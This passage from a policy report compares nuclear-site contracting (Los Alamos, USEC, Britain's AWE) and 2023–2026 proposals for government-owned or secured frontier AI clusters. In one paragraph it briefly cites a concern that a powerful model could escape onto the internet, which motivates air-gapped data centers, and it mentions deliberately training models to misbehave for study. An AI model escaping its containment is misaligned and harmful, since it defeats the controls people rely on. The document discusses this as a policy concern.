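The consortium also inherited the laboratory's problems. Its inspectors reported 58 existing problems that needed correction, in areas including fire protection, cyber security and the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). One environmental cleanup would cost an estimated $1.7 billion. The list partly protected the government, because the consortium could not easily claim later that it had not known about these problems. A company taking over a training cluster would find such an inspection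 harder, because a physical inspection would not reveal an intruder hidden in the network.

### What the larger fee bought

The University of California had earned less than $10 million a year for running Los Alamos. The new contract offered the consortium up to $73.3 million a year at first, or about 4 percent of the laboratory's expected costs. That maximum would fall to $59.5 million by 2013. Thirty percent of it was guaranteed, and the rest depended on performance.

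NNSA officials said they raised the fee to attract industrial bidders, and it did. They hoped these companies would manage hazardous work better and lower costs. But the consortium reported that its expenses would be about $176 million a year higher than the university's. The higher fee accounted for at most a little over a third of the increase. The rest came from salaries, retirement benefits and New Mexico taxes that the university had not had to pay. The laboratory's budget stayed at about $2 billion, so the consortium had to cover the increase through attrition and cuts to travel, equipment and subcontracts.

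Scientists worried that managers would pursue the fee at the expense of research. A committee of outside experts investigated this for the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), which also covered Livermore, where a similar consortium had taken over. The committee asked dozens of scientists and engineers for specific examples and received none. Typically 10 percent or less of the performance fee depended on the quality of science, so the fee gave managers little reason either to distort research or to improve it. The committee concluded that the new contracts had left less money for research but had not biased how managers ran it.

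That finding rests on interviews, some with laboratory directors who had an obvious stake in the answer. The cost estimates were also uncertain. Livermore's director estimated the added overhead at $130 million a year, and the committee estimated it at $70 million. Federal officials there said pension savings had offset much of the increase.

The consortium had a poor record on hazardous work. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report* (2019) recounts that the consortium failed to meet safety requirements from 2012 through 2015. It shut a nuclear facility from June 2013 to September 2016 to correct problems. The waste drum that burst in 2014 was one cause of the underground repository's closure for nearly three years. Recovery work cost hundreds of millions of dollars, several times the largest annual fee the consortium could have earned.

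The contract could have lasted until 2026, but the consortium did not earn enough extra years, so the NNSA held another competition. Four teams bid, and the winner, Triad National Security, took over in November 2018.

| Operator of Los Alamos | Members | Annual fee | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, 1943 to 2006 | The university alone | Under $10 million in its later years | Repeated extensions |
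| Los Alamos National Security, 2006 to 2018 | The university, Bechtel, BWX Technologies, Washington Group | Up to $73.3 million | 7 years, with up to 13 more for good performance |
| Triad National Security, since 2018 | The university, Battelle, Texas A&M University System | Lower, for an expected saving of $76 million over 10 years | 5 years, with five 1-year options |

Staff again changed employers without changing jobs. Triad's president, Thomas Mason, told the university's regents that his team had sent 10,200 job offers. "We have to hire all of the Los Alamos National Lab ..." he said, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex.

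The NNSA estimated that the competition cost about $14.8 million. It told Congress that the change of operator had disrupted no work, though it based this on its own annual evaluation. GAO noted that the agency's report on costs and benefits did not mention any expected improvement in the laboratory's safety culture, though officials had called safety a main reason for the change.

All three members of Triad are nonprofits. In ExchangeMonitor's *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1* (2018), Mason argued that a return to nonprofit management was crucial to avoiding the consortium's mistakes. But he was speaking for the winning bidder, and the university was also a nonprofit when it ran the laboratory during the security failures that prompted the first competition. In December 2022 the NNSA exercised all five of its options at once, keeping Triad until November 2028 (Leone,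 2022, *LANL prime is latest to have entire option package picked up*). It had done the same for two other weapons-site operators that year, so the extension is weak evidence about Triad in particular.

### How trust decayed between the department and its operators

The National Research Council's committee was more worried about the relationship between the NNSA and its laboratories, which it said was becoming dysfunctional. Scientists and managers spent a growing share of their time getting federal approval to work from home, buy office supplies, take computers off the site or bring in visitors without clearances. Sandia's staff had similar complaints even though Sandia had kept the same contractor since 1993, so the committee concluded that the new contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore had not caused the worst problems.

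Congress also created a panel to examine how the nuclear weapons program was run and to consider alternatives. It was led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Augustine and Mies, 2014) assured Congress that the nuclear deterrent was still viable but criticized how the government ran the organizations that maintained it.

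The panel published its final report that November. The National Academies' *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019) lists the panel's main findings, starting with a lack of sustained attention from national leaders and overlapping headquarters staffs at the department and the NNSA. The panel also criticized "wasteful and ineffective transactional oversight", in which officials check individual actions instead of judging results.

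The panel pointed to large cost overruns and delays on construction projects and on work to extend the life of old warheads. While the panel was still gathering facts, Mies described distrust between headquarters staff and people at the plants and laboratories, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA study co chair process cultural changes a priority*. These complaints do not show how much of the overruns poor oversight caused, since complex nuclear projects often run late for technical reasons. Mies (2016) later told a House subcommittee that the root cause was a loss of focus after the Cold War, which had left nuclear weapons as "orphans" in both the executive branch and Congress.

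*NNSA Governance Advisory Panel Likely to Call for Strengthening NNSA Within DOE* (Jacobson 2014) reported, before the panel's final report, that the panel would recommend keeping the weapons program in the Energy Department and giving the program's leaders more authority. The panel had considered more drastic options, including moving the program to the Defense Department. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that opposes the weapons program's expansion, replied that the panel had ignored the program's size and endorsed work that would enrich contractors.

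A second body, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, visited all 17 of the department's laboratories, took testimony, and reported in October 2015. According to *Making the National Labs More Effective* (Conover, 2016), co-chair T.J. Glauthier told Congress that the relationship between the department and the laboratories was "broken". The commission made 36 recommendations, many of them aimed at rebuilding trust and giving the laboratories more freedom to manage themselves.

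The department largely agreed. Ambrose (2016), in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*, noted that the commission was the latest in a long series of studies to reach the same diagnosis, which suggests that earlier agreement had not fixed much. The 2018 Los Alamos contract did include some of the advice. Under it, officials would hold the operator accountable in part for the quality of its leadership, and the laboratory could change staff benefits without permission if the cost was below a set limit.

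The Project on Government Oversight, in *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, rejected the idea that excessive oversight was the laboratories' main problem. It accepted that red tape might be hurting some of them, but argued that recent events at others showed a need for strong supervision. The break-in at Y-12, where federal officials left camera repairs to the contractor, supports this. Complaints about red tape and weak supervision are compatible, because officials can check minor matters such as office supply purchases too closely and still fail to get broken security cameras fixed.

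The commission's co-chairs also told Congress that the relationship tended to be less broken at the laboratories under the department's Office of Science, according to E&E News. Most of those laboratories do open research under the same kind of contract, so the contract by itself probably doesn't destroy trust. Secrets, dangerous materials and a history of publicized failures make officials more cautious. A training cluster would have secrets from its first day, so the officials overseeing it would probably act more like those who oversee the weapons laboratories.

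### Selling the enrichment business

The Atomic Energy Commission built uranium enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s. The chairman of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations recalled at a later hearing that the weapons program stopped needing their output in the 1960s, and the plants switched to making fuel for nuclear power stations. The government was then running a commercial business, with utilities as customers and European companies as competitors.

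The U.S. Department of Energy was also looking for work it could take out of management and operating contracts, so that private firms would carry more of the risk. *Contracting Out*, its guidance from the 1990s, warned that investors would want long contracts and protection from risks they could not control, and would be wary of activities where the government was the only buyer. Enrichment had many buyers, so it looked like a good candidate for an outright sale.

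In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that took over the Energy Department's uranium enrichment business in July 1993. The government sold the company in a public stock offering in July 1998. The sale raised about $1.9 billion, roughly $800 million more than officials had estimated, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment*. The department kept ownership of the plants and leased them to the company.

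USEC had lost more than 60 percent of its stock market value by October 2000. Its plants used an old process that needed far more electricity than its foreign competitors' centrifuges. It ended enrichment at Portsmouth in 2001 and put its hopes in a new American centrifuge that it struggled to finance.

The government could not treat USEC as an ordinary failing company, because USEC had two national security jobs. It was the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. This uranium arrived as diluted reactor fuel and competed with USEC's own product. USEC was also the only company that could supply the fuel the department needed to make tritium, a radioactive gas used in American warheads. The department held that international agreements required it to use uranium enriched with American technology for this fuel.

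The department therefore kept helping the company. Before the sale, it had given USEC about 45,000 metric tons of uranium, roughly a fifth of which turned out to contain too much technetium, a radioactive metal. GAO's *U.S. Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2006) describes how the department compensated the company for the cleanup without admitting liability. In 2012 the department arranged uranium transfers to keep Paducah open for another year. GAO concluded that the department probably lacked legal authority for the largest transfer. The department disagreed, citing the Atomic Energy Act.

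USEC stopped enriching uranium in May 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. A month later, according to GAO (2014), the department announced that it would manage the centrifuge's continued development itself. USEC survived under the name Centrus Energy. The government no longer had a domestic producer of the enriched uranium fuel it needed for tritium production, and it had two contaminated plants to dismantle. It has since turned to leasing land at those sites for AI data centers.

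The government gave up the profits and day-to-day decisions in the sale but still needed what the company made, so it did not leave the enrichment business as the sale's supporters had expected. A government that sold or leased a cluster to a developer would run a similar risk if the military came to depend on the developer's models.

### Britain's warhead factory returns to the ministry

Britain designs, makes and maintains its nuclear warheads at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). In 1993 the Ministry of Defence hired Hunting-BRAE to run it under a GOCO arrangement. In 1999 the ministry awarded a 25-year contract to AWE Management Ltd, a joint venture that by 2020 belonged to Lockheed Martin (51 percent), Serco and Jacobs.

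In July 2019, the ministry invoked a clause that let it consider other arrangements before the contract expired. *UK government to retake control of its atomic weapons management from industry* (Defense News, 2020) reported in November 2020 that the ministry would own AWE plc, the company that ran the sites, and appoint its board. The change took effect on July 1, 2021, as the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, confirmed to Parliament in *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2021).

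Ministers said that direct ownership would make the UK Ministry of Defence more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent and let it invest in the workforce, infrastructure and skills needed for a replacement warhead. The ministry told a parliamentary committee that the old contract had been a way to transfer risk to industry and that the change would bring that risk fully back to the ministry, but it did not claim that security had been poor.

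Transferring risk makes most sense when the customer can drop a supplier that fails. Britain has only one warhead factory, so the ministry would have had to rescue the program regardless of the contract's terms. This probably weakened the case for paying contractors to bear the risk.

*No Go for GOCO*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, described the old model's flaws as clear but warned that the new one did not guarantee improvement. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the change would affect the timetable of the replacement warhead program, ministers withheld further details of the program, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the new model is better.

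The change of owner was less disruptive than either handover at Los Alamos, because the operating company continued and only its ownership and board changed. Private firms kept a role. Wallace said that AWE would keep using outside specialists, who would help manage its construction projects and contracts. In July 2022 the ministry also took on a possible future cost by giving the trustees of AWE's pension scheme a government guarantee.

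## Proposals for government-owned AI development, 2023 to 2026

Britain took back a warhead factory that it had hired companies to run. In frontier AI, by contrast, private companies own the models and buy or rent the computers, so anyone who wants the government to do more has to say what it should acquire. Since 2023, writers have suggested secure data centers, a share in a joint venture, entire companies, and a laboratory that would only test other people's models. Most have said less about who would be responsible for security than about what to acquire.

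### Air-gapped data centers and "The Project"

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, May 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed government-owned data centers. He worried more about a powerful model escaping onto the internet than about theft, so the sites would be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. An office in the Department of Energy might oversee them.

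Officials would sort research into three tiers. Companies could freely continue low-risk work, such as products that use existing models. To build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. They could do the largest training runs only inside the government's data centers, under official oversight.

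Hammond would use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough measure of its risk, and officials might have to lower the threshold whenever someone found a more efficient method. The proposal depends on compelling developers to use a secure cluster, because the cluster protects only the models trained there and a developer racing its rivals has little reason to move to a slower site voluntarily.

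He also wanted the government to pay for experiments with no commercial value, including training models to misbehave so that researchers could study them. This part of his case most resembles the case for the ammunition plants of 1940, which private investors would not build either. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, at a time when the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million.

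Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticized the company's security in an internal memo, published an influential series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. One of them, "The Project", predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. This was mainly a forecast, though he also called such a project the only sane option.

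Aschenbrenner imagined the laboratories merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the government to seize the laboratories. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and work under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. The government would eventually provide physical security for the data centers. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did with the 707 after building bombers.

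Aschenbrenner argued that a private company probably could not withstand a state that made stealing its model weights a top priority, and that this alone justified a government project. That goes further than RAND's view that companies would probably need government help. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing also suggests a security-cleared private plant rather than a GOCO facility. He noted that his plan would leave private companies with an unprecedented role in a technology he compared to weapons of mass destruction, and he was not confident that a government project would be competent.

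### Public AI and the hiring problem

In September 2024, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Ganesh Sitaraman and Pascal, proposed a fully public alternative in which the government would own data centers, build its own models and hire the staff to run them. Private companies would continue to operate, under rules like those for utilities. For example, the government might stop chip makers from also running cloud services or developing models. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, also co-wrote *Public Factories*, the defense of the wartime plants.

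Their main concern was that if a few firms supplied all of the government's AI, one of them could raise its prices or withhold a service over a political disagreement. As an example, they cited Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. They also thought contracting out had left agencies without the expertise to judge what they were buying.

Sitaraman and Pascal also argued, on security grounds, that if someone did build a superintelligent system, public employees should encounter it first, in a closed and classified facility, because the government is "generally quite good" at protecting dangerous materials and secrets. The security record at Los Alamos and Y-12 makes that assessment seem generous. A supporter of public operation could blame the contractors there, but federal supervisors also made serious mistakes.

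Glenn Lockwood, who had worked on government supercomputing as a contractor before moving into the AI infrastructure business, published an exasperated reply, *A critique of the call for public AI*. He called the workforce the biggest obstacle, arguing that agencies cannot simply buy AI expertise because competitive salaries would exceed the president's and ambitious people dislike slow organizations. He also thought public computing lagged well behind industry, and he challenged the government's laboratories to train a trillion-parameter model to completion on one of their largest machines, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it. He asked what would happen to the computers when Congress failed to pass a budget. During one such lapse, his own employer, a contractor, had kept paying him.

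His most useful objection for a GOCO cluster was that the Vanderbilt paper overlooked the Department of Energy's laboratories, where contractors have long worked with the computer industry on national supercomputers. This is an argument against public operation, not public ownership. Hiring through a contractor would avoid civil service rules but not the cost of AI salaries, which the department would have to defend to Congress.

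Lockwood was less convincing on security. He claimed that the facilities where companies train frontier models are at least as well protected as classified data centers, but he gave no evidence, and the 2026 assessment that put these companies at roughly SL3 suggests otherwise. His request for evidence that the government does better than industry was more reasonable, because the nuclear record cannot provide it.

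### The call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The plan was to buy from companies on a large scale, and it did not mention government-owned sites like those of the original Manhattan Project.

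In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such nuclear analogies were misdirecting policy. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, which would cause harm within the hour, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model to the public and the harm may come later, when some people use it maliciously. Atomic bombs were never sold to the public, so the nuclear precedent offers little guidance on whether to release a model.

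That seriously limits what a government-owned cluster could achieve. It might keep spies away from a model during training, but it would not control what customers did after the company sold them access. The objection is weaker when the concern is theft, because weapons designs and model weights are both secrets that a rival state would spend heavily to copy. The argument for a secure cluster depends only on that similarity, so it would hold even if AI never became a weapon like a bomb.

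Gibbons did find the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person too much power. Many Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress want to limit it. If the government took control of the most powerful AI systems, final authority over them might simply pass from a chief executive to the president. Aschenbrenner wanted the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, which would be a modest check on the president's power.

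### A project that investors pay for

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how a national project might work in practice for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, AI researchers and data center executives. They concluded that if one department had to lead, it would probably be the Department of Energy, because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and security.

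Most of the specialists the brothers consulted, including some inside the government, did not think the government could run such a project well from day to day. The brothers therefore proposed limiting the government's role to general supervision and close monitoring of security, the chain of command, and control of the AI itself, while AI companies supplied the technical expertise. One option was for the department to sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centers to oversee the work. A management and operating contract divides security and operation in a very similar way.

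Harris and Harris proposed a different funding model because they doubted that Congress would pay for everything. Large technology companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget and more than 12 times Hammond's $24 billion estimate of the Manhattan Project's total cost in today's money. Private investors would fund the AI itself and profit from any models the project could safely sell. The government would fund security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to support. Congress would provide this money without an expiration date, which would partly answer Lockwood's worry about budget lapses.

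Investors who bought the chips would presumably want to keep them, or at least have a claim on the weights, which would complicate government title to the equipment. The brothers worked out most of the roles in a GOCO arrangement but did not say who would hold title to the chips or the weights.

Some of their evidence supports better security regardless of who owns the site. A former special forces operator who toured a data center worth about $2 billion judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers withheld the method, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but they said cheap additions would block the simplest versions of the attack. A private owner could install those after a briefing from someone who knew the threat.

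Their findings on supply chains suggest that government ownership would improve security less than it might seem to. A single company in Taiwan, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the small controllers that monitor servers, and these chips keep running even when the server is off. A government cluster built quickly would probably use the same controllers as everyone else. The brothers wanted the government to encourage a secure replacement with research money and guaranteed purchases, which it could do without owning any AI computers.

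*America's Superintelligence Project* also claimed that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. This claim rests mostly on interviews, and parts of the published text are blacked out. Known cases, such as a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets, don't show that every company has been penetrated. The report also insisted that the project would have to disrupt rival countries' AI programs from the start. A commercial operator might hesitate to share a site with that work, since it could make the cluster a more attractive target.

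### Shareholders instead of a state project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative to nationalization in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). People and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. The host government would regulate these companies and could insist on vetting their technical staff, but would promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom expected existing property law to hold up better than a new institution designed in a hurry, and thought rival countries might be less hostile if they could invest.

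Bostrom tested the claim that a national project would be fairer by using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimated that worldwide stock ownership is slightly more equal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. The difference depends on the assumption that foreigners would gain nothing from an American project.

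Bostrom's plan for foreign investment in an AI developer is an argument against government ownership of the company. If the government owned only a secure building and its computers, foreign investors could still hold shares in the developer that used them. But two parts of the plan would conflict with a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) contract. Bostrom would allow investors from a single country, even a rival, to own perhaps 20 percent of the company, a stake that might not pass the Department of Energy's checks on foreign influence. He would also spread data centers across several countries, where security allowed, so that no government could easily seize them, whereas designers of a secure cluster would prefer as few sites as possible.

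### A contractor-run laboratory for testing

The narrowest proposal came after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommended that the Department of Commerce sponsor a new federally funded research and development center, which an outside organization would manage. Its staff would evaluate AI models, look for security flaws, develop standards and advise on export controls.

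The laboratory's researchers would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained, and would not train frontier models from scratch. Their computing might still cost millions of dollars a year. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a comparison for the full version, the federation cited the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

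The federation chose a contractor-run center largely because of hiring. It reported that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum pay of nearly all government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times as much. It hoped that freedom to publish would attract some people who would not join the civil service. That approach would work for a laboratory that studies other people's models, but a secure training cluster could not offer the same freedom. The federation also estimated that a new center takes 12 to 18 months to set up, even at this modest scale.

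### The 2026 fight over owning the companies

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry. The dispute shifted attention from government ownership of data centers to government control of AI companies.

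*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory, presents a thought experiment in which the government demands access to a model, then changes to its behavior, and finally control of the company. A few crucial researchers leave and the rest work less hard. Investors grow nervous, the company struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered, and the government has to rescue it. Classified work then requires clearances, which divide the staff and slow everything down. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

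The sequence is fictional, so it shows how coercion might fail but not how likely that is. It also concerns a company that resists. An operator can normally refuse a GOCO contract, and DuPont returned to atomic work in 1950 on terms it had asked for. Even a willing developer would face the clearance problem. jhallard also noted that automation could weaken the argument. If a laboratory came to depend on about 15 executives supervising automated research, instead of 200 researchers who could leave, the government could manage it much as it manages defense contractors.

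By June, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half the stock of the large AI companies, and news outlets had reported early talks between senior Trump administration officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about equity stakes or profit sharing. Adam Thierer opposed both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He called outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit sharing "soft" nationalization. He argued that under either one, officials would start deciding which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and competition would no longer sort good ideas from bad ones. He preferred broad taxes or general regulations.

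Thierer's alternatives address wealth and safety better than espionage, since a tax does not protect a model from a foreign intelligence service. A government cluster that one developer used by choice would leave the market mostly intact. His objection becomes much stronger if Congress requires every large training run to happen on government premises, as Hammond wanted, because officials would then decide who got access and when.

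In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. They doubted that either company would ever be sustainably profitable. Their plan would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like the national laboratories, under closer supervision by Congress, and local or regional public bodies would run the computing, as they do with water and electricity.

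Schneier and Sanders would also turn the companies into government agencies with salaries comparable to the civil service's, and researchers who objected could leave. The agencies would be unlike most national laboratories, whose staff work for contractors. Schneier and Sanders did not discuss espionage. They wanted the most important models to be open and transparent, and if that meant publishing the weights, the government would not need a secure cluster to protect them.

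The last proposal, Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), returned to the military's own equipment. It blamed the military's dependence on private AI on a policy shift that began in the late 1970s and sped up over the next two decades, as the government gave up its own capacity to produce weapons and maintain systems. One example was the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but the data company Palantir owns the platform and licenses it back to the government. Under the Department of Energy's standard data clause, the government would normally have kept ownership.

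Toh and Mullins wanted the Pentagon to keep buying commercial technology but also to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems, especially the data systems, and to accept some inefficiency and upfront cost in return. Hiring a contractor to run a government plant would only partly rebuild that ability, because much of the expertise would still belong to the contractor.

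### Who would own, run and secure what

| Date | Proposal | What the government would own | Who would run it | Who would secure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Foundation for American Innovation | Data centers and their computers | AI companies, under federal project officials | Government |
| June 2024 | Situational Awareness | Unsettled; perhaps a share in a joint venture | AI laboratories and cloud companies, with the government | Government, including at the data centers |
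| September 2024 | Sitaraman and Pascal | Data centers, data and its own models | Public employees | Government |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission | Unspecified | Companies under federal contracts | Unspecified |
| April 2025 | Harris and Harris | Unspecified; investors would fund the AI | AI companies, under federal supervision | Government would fund and monitor it |
| 2025 | Bostrom | Nothing, or some shares | A widely held company | The company, under government rules |
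| After July 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | Perhaps some computers for testing | A contractor | Unspecified |
| By June 2026 | Senator Sanders | Half of each large AI company | The companies, with the government as half owner | The companies, unless the rules changed |
| August 2026 | Schneier and Sanders | Research arms of failed companies; local or regional bodies might own the computing | Public agencies | Unspecified |
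| October 2026 | Toh and Mullins | Key military AI systems, especially for data | The Pentagon, with commercial suppliers | The Pentagon, presumably |

Hammond's plan comes closest to a GOCO facility in what the government would own, and the Harris brothers' plan comes closest in how it assigns roles. Neither includes a contract. Hammond did not say who would own the weights after a company trained its model on the government's machines. The Harris brothers offered investors a share of the profits but did not say who could copy the model or take it elsewhere.

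## Who would own the buildings, chips and weights

The Department of Energy already owns several supercomputers that contractors run for it. Three of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, were among the four fastest machines in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, so it omits most big commercial AI clusters.

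The department used to buy such machines outright. Since 2025 it has also leased one, asked private investors to finance another, and offered land to companies that would own whatever they built there. These deals indicate what officials and companies will agree to on buildings and chips, but they offer little evidence about who would own a frontier model.

### Machines the government buys

The government already has a GOCO computer for secret work in El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons for the NNSA. AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it under a contract worth about $600 million, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as the Energy Department's system. A consortium that includes the University of California and Bechtel runs it along with the rest of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and El Capitan's main work takes place on a classified network. El Capitan draws only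 about 30 megawatts, while the AI campus that the department announced for Paducah in 2026 would draw 60 times as much.

The operator often buys the equipment. UChicago Argonne, the company that runs Argonne National Laboratory, issued a *Request for Proposal* for a cluster called Artemis, asking suppliers for a fixed price on hardware, software, installation and maintenance. Its contract with the Department of Energy made it responsible for obtaining them, but the department owns the equipment. An AI developer that became an operator could likewise use its knowledge of chips and suppliers to buy equipment, although federal officials would review the larger purchases.

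Buying this way is slow. In October 2025 the department announced Discovery, a successor to Frontier at Oak Ridge. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) places it under the "traditional procurement model", with delivery in 2028. Oak Ridge expects it to be ready for use in 2029, according to Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). A frontier developer that waited four years for a machine would probably see its rivals install two or three newer generations of chips.

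### Machines that companies help pay for

On the same day, the department announced Lux, a smaller machine at Oak Ridge, on very different terms. An official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing power. The official seemed to mean Discovery as well, but the department's announcement applied the new model only to Lux.

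Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that the laboratory is leasing the Lux supercomputer, not buying it. Oak Ridge operates the machine and provides the data, space, power and cooling. AMD supplies nearly everything inside and a share of the funding, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). The announced total for Lux and Discovery is more than $1 billion in public and private money, with no breakdown by machine or between the government and the companies.

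The arrangement also splits Lux's computing time equally between paying customers and the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to speed up science with AI. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the part of the laboratory that operates Lux, counts 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is one server, here with eight AI chips), so each half is equivalent to about 200 servers running nonstop. AMD uses some of the customers' half for its own development and testing. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or about 40 servers running nonstop. Lux has the same moderate security controls as Frontier, a machine for open science, so it was not designed to hold a frontier AI developer's secrets.

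Leasing was faster than buying, but slower than the department had promised. In October 2025, officials said Lux would be running within about six months. It opened to scientific users in November 2026, still more than two years ahead of Discovery. The contract does not explain all of that lead, because Lux uses a chip AMD was already selling, while Discovery needs a new one that is not yet available.

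The larger partnership is at Argonne, outside Chicago. In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it and the cloud company Oracle would build the department's largest AI supercomputer there. The machine, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which developers use to train AI models. A smaller one, Equinox, would have 10,000 and open in the first half of 2026.

The planned ownership of these two machines has not been disclosed. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* refers to "shared investments and shared computing power" but gives no sums. In June 2026, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both machines as "in the planning stages", with Equinox due to go into the laboratory's existing computing building.

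In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities for ideas on how to build, finance and govern a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center on its grounds. The laboratory wants computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the first partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The site, supplier and number of chips match Solstice, so this is probably the same project with a new name and a new financing plan.

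Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* reports that Argonne wants to build the planned center largely without taxpayers' funds, and estimates that the first phase will need at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months. The laboratory's annual budget is a little over $1 billion. Investors could reserve some of the computing power or sponsor it for others. Argonne asked respondents to suggest a form of governance.

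Energy Secretary Chris Wright has described this as a lasting policy. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines", he told an audience in May 2026, GovCIO Media reported, and it would not build them either. The government would have to reverse that position to buy its own frontier cluster.

Partners gain something from their contributions. In October 2026, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis program, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Lilly (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that Nvidia's gift would lead the next generation of American scientists to build their work mostly on Nvidia's products. A laboratory that accepts contributed equipment may find it hard to change suppliers later, even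 if a rival develops a more secure chip.

### Federal land with private plants

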